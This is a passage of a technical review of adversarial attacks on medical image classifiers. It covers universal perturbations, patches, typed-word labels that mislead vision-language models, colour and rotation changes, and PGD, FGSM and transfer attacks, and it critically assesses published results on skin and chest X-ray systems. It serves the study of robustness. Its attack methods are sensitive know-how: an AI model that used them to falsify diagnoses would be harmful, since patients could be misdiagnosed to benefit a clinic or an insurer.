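A single faint perturbation changed the network's answers for more than 80% of skin images in Hirano and colleagues' tests, so many images evidently share directions in which the network is vulnerable, even though deep networks are nonlinear. Their algorithm starts from zero, takes training images in random order, and adds FGSM perturbations computed for individual images to a running total, which it keeps within a limit. They set the limit as a percentage of the average size of an image. When they limited the largest change to any pixel, 4% was about 9.5 brightness levels for skin images and 10 for chest X-rays, close to the 8 levels that Mądry and colleagues allowed for photographs.

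A universal perturbation depends on the training images but not on the image to which the attacker adds it, so an attacker can prepare it before the patient's image exists. Finlayson and colleagues point out that PGD requires digital access to the specific image that will go into the classifier.

The chest X-ray results also show how far these networks are from linear. In a linear classifier with two classes, a fixed perturbation shifts every score by the same amount, so it can push images only one way. On a test set that is half normal and half pneumonia, it could change at most about half of an accurate classifier's answers. For two of the seven networks, VGG16 and VGG19, the universal perturbation changed about 50% of answers, and nearly all images ended up in one class. For Inception V3 it changed about 80%, so it must have turned some normal images into "pneumonia" and some pneumonia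 images into "normal", which is impossible in a linear classifier.

The untargeted universal perturbation for Inception V3 made the model assign most images to just two of the seven skin classes, dermatofibroma and a class of precancerous and very early cancerous lesions. An attacker who perturbs each image separately can choose a different wrong diagnosis for each patient.

An input-dependent attack can alter a new image without running a new search. *LatAtk*, an attack on skin lesion classifiers, uses a generator, a second network that produces the alteration. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass for each new image. The attack is still input-dependent because the alteration varies with the image.

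### Patches

An adversarial patch is a small picture that the attacker pastes over part of an image, replacing pixels instead of adding to them. If $m$ is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the patch, the change to the image $x$ is $m(p - x)$. This change depends on $x$. For example, a white patch changes a dark area much more than a white one. A literal reading of the definition would therefore make every patch input-dependent, even one that the attacker printed before the patient arrived.

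A slightly more general definition avoids this. Suppose the attacker alters an image $x$ by a procedure $h(x, s)$ with settings $s$. The attack is input-dependent if the attacker chooses $s$ based on the image, and universal if the attacker uses the same $s$ for all images. For an added perturbation, $s$ is the perturbation, so the definition is the same as before. For a patch, $s$ is the pattern and its position.

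Finlayson and colleagues trained their patches over the whole training set. They looked for the pattern

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes patch $p$ onto image $x$ at location $l$ after a rotation and scaling $t$, and $\hat y$ is the diagnosis the attacker wants. The average runs over images, locations, rotations and scales, so the pattern has to work on many lesions and in many positions. As a control, they also made "natural" patches from the real image to which the network gave the highest probability of the desired diagnosis. They pasted these at the same scale, with random rotation.

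| Input | Chest X-ray accuracy | Chest X-ray AUROC | Skin accuracy | Skin AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.9% | 0.937 | 87.6% | 0.858 |
| Natural patch | 92.1% | 0.539 | 67.5% | 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 9.7% | 0.004 | 1.37% | 0.000 |

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that adversarial patches are far more potent than natural ones, and the accuracies support this. But natural patches reduced the chest X-ray classifier's AUROC almost to chance, even though its accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. They reduced the skin classifier's AUROC to slightly below chance.

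The 0% accuracies in the table imply that the attack used some information about each image. A single patch trained to produce "malignant" cannot bring accuracy to 0%, because the classifier stays correct on lesions that are malignant. To reach 0%, the attacker needs a patch for each wrong answer and must know the correct diagnosis to choose between them. The alteration then depends on the image only through its label, as with FGSM on a linear classifier. An attacker who always wants the same answer, such as a clinic that profits from "malignant" diagnoses, needs only one patch and doesn't need to know the label.

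A much cruder attack on a different kind of model also depends only on the label. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on 52 dermoscopic images. Each image had one small word in a corner, "benign" on the 26 melanomas and "malign" on the 26 ordinary moles. The experimenters needed each lesion's diagnosis to pick the opposite word, but they did not need to compute anything from the pixels.

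A patch can also work without any optimisation if the network has learned to rely on a feature unrelated to the disease. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, inserting coloured patches into images of malignant lesions lowered the classifier's sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it recognises as malignant) from 0.886 to 0.191. After retraining intended to correct this, the patches still lowered sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. An ordinary-looking object can therefore affect a classifier more than Finlayson and colleagues' natural patches did.

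Physical attacks on the camera push the attacker towards a universal pattern, because anything on the lens affects every photograph. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks study finds* reports that Junsei Oda and Kazuhiro Takemoto manipulated commercial skin cancer apps by putting a nearly invisible printed sticker on the camera. Takemoto also co-wrote the universal perturbation study.

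### Blur, contrast and noise

Blur, low contrast and noise are ordinary faults of medical images. A scanner may blur every X-ray equally, but nobody chose that amount of blur to cause errors. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues turned these faults into attacks by searching, for each image, for the weakest distortion that caused an error. They used the same kind of search with FGSM, but for these distortions it needed only the predicted label.

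By the definition above, this is an input-dependent attack, though the only thing the attacker fits to the image is one number. It resembles DeepFool on a linear classifier, where the direction is fixed and only the distance varies. On 200 test images, the white-box versions changed accuracy as follows:

| Network | Unaltered | Blur | Contrast reduction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 70% | 4% | 10% | 32% |
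| NASNet-Large | 73% | 6% | 41% | 30% |

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe these attacks, together with the score-based ones, as almost unsuccessful, but the accuracies they report for blur contradict this. However, they found that most of the blurred, low-contrast and noisy images were easy to spot by eye.

The blur result also shows why the per-image search matters. Of the 200 images, 93 had a disease label and 107 had none. If blurring had pushed every image towards the same answer, accuracy could not have fallen below 46.5%. Accuracy fell to 4%, so blur must have made some diseased lungs look healthy to the network and some healthy lungs look diseased. This result does not show that applying one mild blur to all 200 images would do similar damage.

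### Colour and rotation

Changing the colour or angle of an image can change a classifier's diagnosis even when the mole looks the same to a dermatologist. Xinyi Du-Harpur of King's College London and colleagues demonstrated this in a letter, *Clinically Relevant Vulnerabilities of Deep Machine Learning Systems for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2021). They built a network to distinguish melanoma from benign melanocytic nevi, then altered the colour balance of images or rotated them in ways that made the network misdiagnose them. When they retrained the network on different data, it had similar weaknesses, so the original training images were probably not the only cause.

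An attack is input-dependent if the attacker searches for the rotation angle or colour shift that changes the classifier's prediction for one particular melanoma image. The attacker adjusts a few numbers instead of every pixel value. The perturbation budget is a poor measure of such an attack, because rotation can change most pixel values by a large amount. A dermatologist has little reason to object to a rotated dermoscopic image, because it has no natural top, but a radiologist would immediately notice a chest X-ray on its side.

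The same colour shift can also occur without an attacker. Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020), a news report on the letter, adds that diagnostic accuracy varied between photographs from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera. Du-Harpur and colleagues thought differences in colour balance might partly explain this. They suggested retraining networks on adversarial images and standardising how clinics take the pictures. Standardisation would reduce accidental shifts but would not stop someone from editing the file afterwards.

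Developers already train many networks on altered copies of their images, but the size of the alterations varies widely. Finlayson and colleagues rotated skin images through the full 360°, while Hirano and colleagues rotated theirs by at most 5° in either direction. Turning a mole by 90° would therefore be within the range used to train the first group's network but outside the range used for the second group's.

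Such training may not be enough. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* measured how melanoma predictions responded to changes in brightness and contrast, horizontal flips and rotation. The median change in one model's predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014. Yet in one test set, that model gave inconsistent answers for 16 of 101 lesions, probably in large part because their probabilities were already close to the cut-off. Often several changes could each reverse the prediction for the same lesion.

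The experimenters applied the changes systematically, with no target in mind. An attacker could try the same changes on a single melanoma image and submit only the version that the classifier labels benign. Choosing among the changes based on the classifier's output would make the attack input-dependent, even though the changes themselves would be identical, and would require one query per change.

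## How often the attacks succeed when the attacker has the model

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can make it mislabel nearly every image. In white-box tests on skin and chest X-ray classifiers, iterative attacks usually reduce accuracy to 1% or less. The tests differ in the size of perturbation they allow and in how well the classifier performed before the attack, and both affect how much a result of 0% means.

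### Accuracies of zero

Finlayson and colleagues attacked their pneumothorax and melanoma classifiers with PGD, using 20 steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.02. They had kept all of each patient's X-rays in either the training set or the test set, and had removed from the healthy group anyone who also had an X-ray labelled pneumothorax.

| Classifier and input | Accuracy | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
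| Pneumothorax, unaltered images | 94.9% | 0.937 | 96.1% |
| Pneumothorax, PGD | 0.00% | 0.000 | 100.0% |
| Melanoma, unaltered images | 87.6% | 0.858 | 94.1% |
| Melanoma, PGD | 0.00% | 0.000 | 100.0% |

The AUROC of zero follows from the accuracy of zero. If a two-class classifier gets every image wrong, it gives every diseased image a disease probability below 50% and every healthy image one above 50%, so every healthy image ranks above every diseased one.

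Both classifiers assigned higher confidence to their wrong answers under attack than to their answers on unaltered images. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, which moves the image far past the decision boundary. A hospital that asked doctors to review only low-confidence diagnoses would therefore have missed these images.

The attack also made classifiers label healthy images as diseased and diseased images as healthy. It could help a clinic that profits from unnecessary surgery or an insurer that wants to refuse treatment.

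Finlayson and colleagues do not state the pixel scale for their $\epsilon$ of 0.02. It would be about five brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half on a scale from −1 to 1.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran more attacks, ten in all, on two weaker classifiers that separated "disease" from "no finding", using 200 test X-rays. The five gradient-based attacks (FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool and L-BFGS) reduced both networks' accuracy to 0%, except that DeepFool left NASNet-Large with 1%, or about two images classified correctly.

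The researchers then replaced the networks' max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an internal map, with average pooling, which keeps the mean. They expected this to make the networks more resistant, because one altered value counts for less in an average. All five gradient attacks still reduced accuracy to 0%.

These zeros are weaker evidence than the ones in the table above. The networks classified only 70% and 73% of unaltered images correctly, and always choosing "no finding" would have been correct for 53.5%. The attacks also had no fixed size limit. The software searched for whatever size changed the label, and a search like that nearly always succeeds. The size needed to change each label would be more informative, but the published results give only accuracy, AUROC and a rough judgement of how visible the changes were.

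The networks' confidence was so different here because the software searched for the smallest change that would cross the boundary. After successful attacks on diseased images, the networks gave their answers with probabilities of only about 0.50 to 0.55. A rule that sent uncertain cases to a doctor could have caught these images.

Blur did enough damage to contradict the description of the gradient-free attacks as "almost unsuccessful", as the previous section explained. Local search, which greedily looks for sensitive pixels, also contradicts it in one case, where it reduced the accuracy of NASNet-Large from 73% to 32%. But it had no effect on the version with average pooling, and it reduced the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 by only five percentage points. The single-pixel attack failed on every image. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attribute this to the lack of colour in X-rays, but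 the reason may be that one pixel matters little in an image with tens of thousands of them.

### How small the perturbation can be

Ma and colleagues fixed the budget in advance and varied it from 0.2/255 to 5/255. They attacked ResNet-50 classifiers with FGSM, 40 steps of the basic iterative method, 20 steps of PGD and 20 steps of the $L_\infty$ version of Carlini-Wagner. At 1/255 they got these results for pneumothorax and for malignant skin lesions:

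| Attack, $\epsilon$ = 1/255 | Chest accuracy | Chest AUROC | Skin accuracy | Skin AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 0.61 | 87.62% | 0.79 |
| FGSM | 1.90% | 0.01 | 29.98% | 0.21 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.00% | 0.00 | 0.21% | 0.00 |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00 | 0.43% | 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00% | 0.00 | 0.21% | 0.00 |

The skin test set has 533 images, and the network classified 467 of them correctly before any attack. The accuracies under attack correspond to whole numbers of images only if they are percentages of those 467. If so, FGSM left 140 images correctly classified, PGD left two, and the other two attacks left one each.

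All four attacks had the same budget, so a successful perturbation existed within that budget for almost all of the 140 images on which FGSM failed. FGSM missed these perturbations because it uses only one gradient, computed at the original image. A hospital that tested this classifier with FGSM alone would have wrongly concluded that it could withstand attack on about three in ten lesions.

For 0.3/255, the researchers give exact figures only for chest X-rays. They trained one version of the classifier with a third class, "mass", and another with a fourth, "nodule".

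| Attack, $\epsilon$ = 0.3/255 | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| FGSM | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
| Basic iterative method | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
| PGD | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that medical classifiers with more classes are even more vulnerable. But their attacks were untargeted, so each added class was one more wrong answer that counted as a success. A nodule is also essentially a small mass, so a very small change to the image may be enough to confuse the two. Accuracy on unattacked images fell by nearly ten percentage points as classes were added, which suggests that more images were already close to a decision boundary before any attack.

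Saving an image rounds its pixels to whole brightness levels, which would erase a change as small as 0.3/255. That change is 0.3 of a level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The images in this experiment ran from −1 to 1. If the budget is on that scale too, 0.3/255 is 0.15 of a level and 1/255 is half a level. The result therefore measures how close the images lie to the network's decision boundary. To exploit it, an attacker would have to change the pixel values after the software had loaded the file, or use a file format with finer steps.

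The chest classifier's low AUROC also limits what its fall to 0% accuracy shows. If the network labeled nearly every X-ray "no finding" before the attack, almost all its correct answers were on healthy X-rays, and the fall mainly reflects false alarms. The drop in accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' classifier is better evidence that an attack can hide a pneumothorax.

A melanoma network of a different design failed at similar perturbation sizes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a network with an attention module, which gives some regions of the image more weight than others. Before the attack, its accuracy was 87.5% and its AUROC was 0.744. One PGD step at 2/255 reduced the accuracy to 10.8%, and four steps at 4/255 reduced it to 0.0%.

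The reported share of changed predictions, 85.5%, is slightly inconsistent with these numbers, because accuracy cannot fall from 87.5% to zero unless at least 87.5% of the predictions change. An error of this size would not alter the conclusion.

Xu and colleagues also trained a generator to produce the perturbations, as in *LatAtk*. With maximum changes of 7 and 11, presumably in brightness levels, it reduced the melanoma classifier's accuracy on the validation images to 30.1% and 21.9%. PGD lowered accuracy much further with a smaller maximum change, because it follows the gradient for each image instead of relying on what the generator learned from other images.

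### Pneumonia-only classifiers

The chest X-ray attacks above were on classifiers for pneumothorax or a mixture of diseases. The best tests on networks that only separate pneumonia from normal lungs came later, and their results are consistent with the earlier ones.

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained each network design from scratch ten times on different random splits of the Kermany collection of children's X-rays, then attacked about 150 test images per class. Their ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 96.9%, but its accuracy fell to 0.83% under 20 steps of PGD with an $\epsilon$ of 1. The unit of $\epsilon$ is presumably one brightness level, since the tested values run up to 10 while the pixels run from 0 to 1.

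Random splitting can put X-rays of the same child in both the training and test data. This may inflate the accuracy measured before the attack, but it hardly affects the attack.

More recently, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) tested pneumonia and skin cancer classifiers under identical conditions in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. They took 256 test images, half of them showing disease, from each of two datasets, the Kermany set for pneumonia and the 2019 ISIC challenge set for skin cancer, whose labels they reduced to malignant or benign. Fifty steps of PGD directly on the classifiers brought the AUROC to 0.00 at each of five budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

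This is the easiest of the white-box results to interpret, because the classes are balanced and the AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. The smallest budget is at most half a brightness level, or a quarter of a level if it is on the −1 to 1 scale stated for the main results. The same caution about rounding therefore applies to the lowest budgets, but not to 8/255, which is at least four whole levels.

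*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, instead of PGD, so its result depends less on the settings of any one method. At 4/255, ordinary networks had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of at most 0.04% on five medical datasets, including PneumoniaMNIST, a repackaged version of the Kermany set. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than the images radiologists read.

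All three tests of pneumonia classifiers used the Kermany images, which are X-rays of children, so their results may not hold for adults. Attacks on other chest classifiers do not always reduce accuracy to zero. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner brought several classifiers close to chance.

### Are medical classifiers unusually easy to fool?

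Ma and colleagues argue that medical image networks are easier to attack than networks that classify everyday photographs. Strong attacks on their medical networks generally succeeded with perturbations of less than 1/255, whereas attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255. They take the 8/255 figure from an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues.

The figures are not directly comparable, because the one for photographs comes from targeted attacks. Making a classifier assign a photograph to one chosen class out of a thousand is much harder than causing any error. The medical tasks mostly had two classes, so the attacker only had to move an image across the single boundary between them.

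Untargeted attacks on photographs also succeed with very small changes. DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet, given earlier, was 0.19% of the image's length. For an image of medium brightness, the typical change per pixel is about a quarter of a brightness level, although DeepFool can change some pixels much more than others. Medical classifiers may still be easier to attack, but showing this would require the same kind of attack on medical and photograph classifiers, ideally with the same number of classes.

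Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference, the first of which is texture. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change most affects the loss, and found that the marked regions were much larger in some medical images than in photographs. They suggest that rich biological texture draws the network's attention to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more places to alter. They call this a partial explanation because some photographs also have complex textures.

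Their second and main explanation is that the networks are too large for the task. ResNet-50 was designed to distinguish a thousand kinds of everyday object. In one of its middle layers, they found simpler patterns for medical images than for photographs. They argue that an oversized network trained on a simple task develops a sharp loss surface, where the loss rises steeply around each image.

To show this, they moved images in two directions at once:

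$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon_1 g + \epsilon_2 g^{\perp}$$

Here $g$ is the sign of the network's own input gradient and $g^{\perp}$ is a direction from separately trained surrogate models. As both step sizes increased from 0 to 8/255, the loss climbed extremely steeply around the medical images but stayed fairly flat around the photographs.

The plots are better evidence that the loss rises steeply than that the network's excess size is the cause. In a two-class problem, the classifier is wrong once the loss exceeds 0.69, the value for a probability of 50%. A loss that passes 0.69 within a tiny distance is therefore the same vulnerability described in another way. Testing whether excess size causes it would require changing the network while keeping the images fixed.

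### Does a smaller network help?

Rodriguez and colleagues used PGD to attack five designs. Four were ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and the fifth, CBR-LargeT, was a plain network with five convolutional layers. All five were about equally accurate on unaltered images. The table gives their average accuracies before and after the attack.

| Network | Pneumonia, unaltered | Pneumonia, PGD, $\epsilon$ = 1 | Melanoma, unaltered | Melanoma, PGD, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 |
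|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.43% | 88.37% | 96.40% | 92.63% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.43% | 15.07% | 95.53% | 53.30% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.46% | 7.10% | 95.03% | 38.17% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.41% | 0.43% | 95.07% | 41.83% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.90% | 0.83% | 95.20% | 43.63% |

The five-layer network resisted attack far better than the rest. On the pneumonia images, it kept 88% of its answers correct under an attack that left ResNet-50 with under 1%. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that hospitals without the means to defend a classifier choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

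The researchers, however, picked the budgets that maximized the difference between the most and least resistant networks, so the table shows that difference at its largest. Among the ResNets, resistance did not strictly follow size. On the melanoma images, ResNet-20 did worst and ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-32, but the accuracies of the two larger networks had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across training runs.

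"Smallest" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the fewest layers or the fewest weights. CBR-LargeT has few layers, but its filters are 7 by 7 and double in number from 32 in the first layer to 512 in the last, which gives it about 8.5 million convolutional weights on colour images. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report weight counts for their ResNets, but a common ResNet-8 design has fewer than 100,000. If theirs is similar, CBR-LargeT resisted the attacks best despite having far more weights than the second-place ResNet-8, and depth or the ResNets' shortcut connections would explain the gap better than the number of weights.

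They also compared saliency maps. The five-layer network's maps concentrated on regions relevant to the disease and barely changed under attack, while ResNet-50's were scattered over areas that do not contribute to a diagnosis. This is consistent with the simpler network relying on more robust features. But the comparison used only FGSM and PGD, and a stronger combination of attacks such as AutoAttack might narrow the gap between the networks.

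Another explanation, which does not depend on size, comes from experiments with "nonrobust features". These are patterns that help to predict the diagnosis, but people cannot interpret them and a tiny perturbation can reverse them. A network that learns to use them becomes more accurate on ordinary images but also more vulnerable to attack.

Mouton and colleagues tested whether medical images contain such patterns. They took training images that a network classified correctly, chose a random class for each, used 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 to make the network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a radiologist, the images would look unchanged and many of the labels would look wrong. The visible signs of disease were no longer related to the labels, so only the faint patterns that the attack had inserted could connect the images to them.

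A new network trained only on this collection scored 81.62% balanced accuracy on the original, correctly labelled pneumonia test images, compared with 50% for guessing. On tissue images with nine classes it scored 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. The perturbations therefore contained real diagnostic information, not just noise that misled one network.

This explains why a classifier can be both accurate and fragile, but other researchers first made the argument about photographs, and it gives no reason for medical classifiers to be more fragile. It is compatible with the size explanation if deeper networks pick up more of these patterns, which is how Rodriguez and colleagues interpret their own saliency maps. Nobody in these studies directly measured whether deeper networks do this.

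### Newer designs

Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other from the first layer. Convolutional networks start with small neighbourhoods of pixels. The published medical tests show that transformers are also vulnerable, but the tests are too weak to show which design is safer.

Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, trained three networks to distinguish five skin conditions, including melanoma and nevus. Under PGD, the transformer's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 27.6%, ResNet-50's from 94.2% to 70.0% and VGG16's from 84.0% to 54.4%. They attribute the difference to the transformer's global attention. However, they planned to compute perturbations on the transformer and test whether these transferred to the convolutional networks. If the figures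 come from that procedure, only the transformer faced a white-box attack, so it would be expected to do worst. They don't report the perturbation budget or the number of steps.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, covering seven attacks on three transformers and four convolutional networks. White-box attacks on the transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on both skin images and chest X-rays. But the models were trained only on ImageNet and never fine-tuned on medical images, and an attack counted as a success whenever the model misclassified the altered image. A model that has never learned the seven skin diagnoses would misclassify most skin images even without an attack, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an attack would change a correct diagnosis.

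The tokenizer study is more informative about new systems. A tokenizer converts an image into a sequence of discrete codes, usually by replacing each piece of its internal representation with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A medical system can then turn the codes back into an image and classify that, or classify the codes directly. Loughzali and colleagues used two methods to attack four tokenizers in both kinds of system. One method uses the correct label and follows gradients through the tokenizer, the reconstructed image and its classifier. The other uses no label and pushes the tokenizer's internal representation past the points where the codes change.

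The table gives the average AUROC over chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina at 2/255.

| Tokenizer | Reconstructed image: unaltered | With label | Without label | Codes: unaltered | With label | Without label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
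| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

Converting an image to codes and back gives no protection against an attacker who has the whole system, since the label-based attack still reversed nearly every ranking. The classifiers that read the codes directly seem to have withstood this attack, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.78, but it followed the gradient of the classifier for reconstructed images. The experiment did not include a white-box attack on the classifiers that read the codes, which would use their own gradients.

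MedITok, the only one of the four tokenizers trained on clinical images, was the most accurate on unaltered images but lost the most accuracy under the label-free attack. The AUROC of its code classifier fell from 0.938 to 0.204 for pneumonia and from 0.834 to 0.378 for skin cancer. UniTok, which has the same architecture but was trained on general images, lost much less accuracy. Loughzali and colleagues caution that other differences in training may contribute to this gap.

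The number of changed codes did not predict how far AUROC fell. A milder version of the label-free attack, which pushed each code only until it changed, altered 99% of MedITok's codes and still left an AUROC of 0.868. The full attack altered about as many codes but moved the internal representation roughly twice as far.

They also tried the label-free attack on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers written questions about medical images and used the MedITok tokenizer to process them. The attacker had the tokenizer but not the language model. On simple questions about image type and body part, the share of answers that stayed correct fell to 59% with a perturbation budget of 2/255, 13% with 4/255 and 1% with 8/255. Random perturbations with a budget of 8/255 left 98% correct.

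The diagnostic questions involved very few images. Among the skin images that the model had first classified correctly, the attack changed the answer to "benign" for all six malignant lesions at every budget. It changed the answer to "malignant" for only one or two of the ten benign lesions at 2/255 and 8/255, and for none at 4/255. The attack had no access to the labels, so it could not have been designed to produce this pattern. The model may tend to answer "benign" when it cannot interpret an image. The attack could not be tested meaningfully on pneumonia because LLaVA-Med answered "no" for all 20 unaltered chest X-rays, ten of which showed the disease.

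## How often they succeed when the attacker lacks the model

An attacker without a classifier's weights can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model, though it may not transfer to the target. The attacker can also query the target with altered images and adjust the perturbation based on the outputs.

A transfer attack requires no access to the target model before the attacker submits the final image, but the attacker cannot know in advance whether it will work. A query attack requires repeated access to the target's outputs, which the attacker can use to confirm success. Most of the medical experiments tested transfer attacks.

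### From one network to another

Finlayson and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 for each task, computed PGD perturbations on it, and used them against the original classifier. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 37.9% on dermoscopy images. It fell to 0% on both tasks when they computed the perturbations on the original classifier. With the transferred perturbations, the original classifier's average confidence was still high, at about 92% for both tasks.

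The AUROCs were much closer to zero, at 0.014 for X-rays and 0.071 for skin. This suggests that the images still classified correctly were mostly from one class. Whenever a classifier gets both a melanoma and a benign mole right, it ranks the melanoma higher, and that pair counts towards the AUROC. If 37.9% of the images in each class had still been classified correctly, these pairs alone would have made the AUROC at least 0.144, twice the reported value. The published results do not show which class it was, though a classifier that misses nearly all melanomas is more dangerous than one that raises false alarms.

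This surrogate had the same design and ImageNet pretraining as the target. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested transfer between two different designs, both trained from scratch. Gradient attacks computed on one network lowered the other's accuracy from 70–73% to 43–59%. Labeling every X-ray "no finding" would have given 53.5% accuracy, and the AUROCs were between 0.40 and 0.59. The attacked networks therefore performed close to chance, whereas the white-box attacks had made them wrong on almost every image.

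Reducing the contrast of X-rays to mislead NASNet-Large raised the accuracy of a different model, Inception-ResNet-v2, from 70% to 81%. The attack software chose the amount of reduction separately for each image, so the amount may have carried information about the correct label.

### Three skin networks

Paschali and colleagues attacked the three networks they had fine-tuned on Dermofit images: Inception V3, Inception V4 and the much more compact MobileNet. They used FGSM, DeepFool and a saliency-map attack to compute perturbations on surrogates, which were independently trained networks of the same three designs, then tested each target on the perturbed images from every surrogate. As a control, they added random noise that left the images as structurally similar to the originals as the attacks did. The table gives accuracies, averaged over the three surrogates for each attack.

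| Target | Unaltered | Random noise | FGSM | DeepFool and saliency map | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 71% | 69% | 52% | 70% | 64% |
| Inception V4 | 81% | 76% | 43% | 73% | 63% |
| MobileNet | 80% | 65% | 27% | 71% | 56% |

FGSM caused nearly all the damage. DeepFool and the saliency-map attack harmed the two Inception networks about as much as random noise did, and harmed MobileNet less than noise did. The averages in the last column therefore combine one attack that transferred with two that hardly did.

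FGSM attacks always worked best when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. For example, MobileNet's accuracy was 21.3% against perturbations from another MobileNet, 27.5% against those from Inception V4 and 33.5% against those from Inception V3.

Paschali and colleagues conclude that networks with similar accuracy can differ widely in robustness, and they strongly prefer Inception V4 to MobileNet. The FGSM results support this. The paper also suggests that depth makes a classifier more resistant, but comparing three networks that differ in many other ways is not enough to establish that.

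Ma and colleagues cite this paper for a fall in accuracy from above 87% to almost 0%. Its tables don't show that fall. The highest accuracy on unaltered skin images is 81%, and the lowest accuracy under attack is 21.3%. The figures Ma and colleagues give fit the white-box results of Finlayson and colleagues, whose classifiers dropped in accuracy from between 87.6% and 94.9% to 0%, so the citation may point to the wrong paper.

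### Why the smallest perturbation transfers badly

DeepFool stops just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary. The target's boundary is usually close by but not in exactly the same place. If it is slightly further from the original image, the perturbation does not reach it.

The three-pixel classifier from earlier can serve as the surrogate. It scores images as $4a - 3b + 5c - 1.5$ and gives the malignant lesion (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) a score of 0.3. Suppose that the target has learned slightly different weights:

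$$z' = 5a - 3b + 4c - 1.75$$

The target model gives the same lesion a score of 0.35, which also classifies it as malignant. DeepFool's perturbation lowers the surrogate's score to −0.006, just enough to change its classification to benign. The same perturbation lowers the target's score by 0.30, to 0.05, so the target still classifies the lesion as malignant. FGSM with a budget of 0.03 lowers the target's score by 0.03 × (5 + 3 + 4) = 0.36, to −0.01, so the target classifies the lesion as benign too.

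FGSM succeeds here because it uses the full perturbation budget, even when a smaller change would flip the surrogate's prediction. Its direction is no better suited to the target model than DeepFool's. An attacker who prefers a minimal attack can get a similar margin by raising $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner formula, which requires the wrong label to lead by more on the surrogate.

The X-ray results of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues are consistent with this. Their software searched for the smallest successful perturbation with every method, including FGSM, so FGSM had no such margin. It transferred no better than DeepFool, leaving Inception-ResNet-v2 with 46% accuracy, compared with 43% for DeepFool. But even these minimal perturbations reduced accuracy to about chance, perhaps because such weak classifiers have many images close to their decision boundaries.

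Bortsova, Wetstein and colleagues measured the effect of perturbation size in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They attacked ChestX-ray14 classifiers with an average AUROC of 0.75. Transferred perturbations limited to about 1.3 brightness levels lowered it to 0.61 with FGSM and 0.65 with PGD. At about 7.7 levels, FGSM lowered it to 0.52 and PGD to 0.45. When they randomly rearranged the pixel values of the same perturbations, the AUROC never fell below 0.72, so most of the drop came from the pattern of the perturbation.

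A white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model, can defeat a chest X-ray classifier almost completely with a change of about one brightness level. In these transfer tests, where the attacker lacked the model, the perturbations became visible before they were very effective. Bortsova and colleagues therefore doubt that medical classifiers are especially easy to attack in that situation.

### Several surrogates at once

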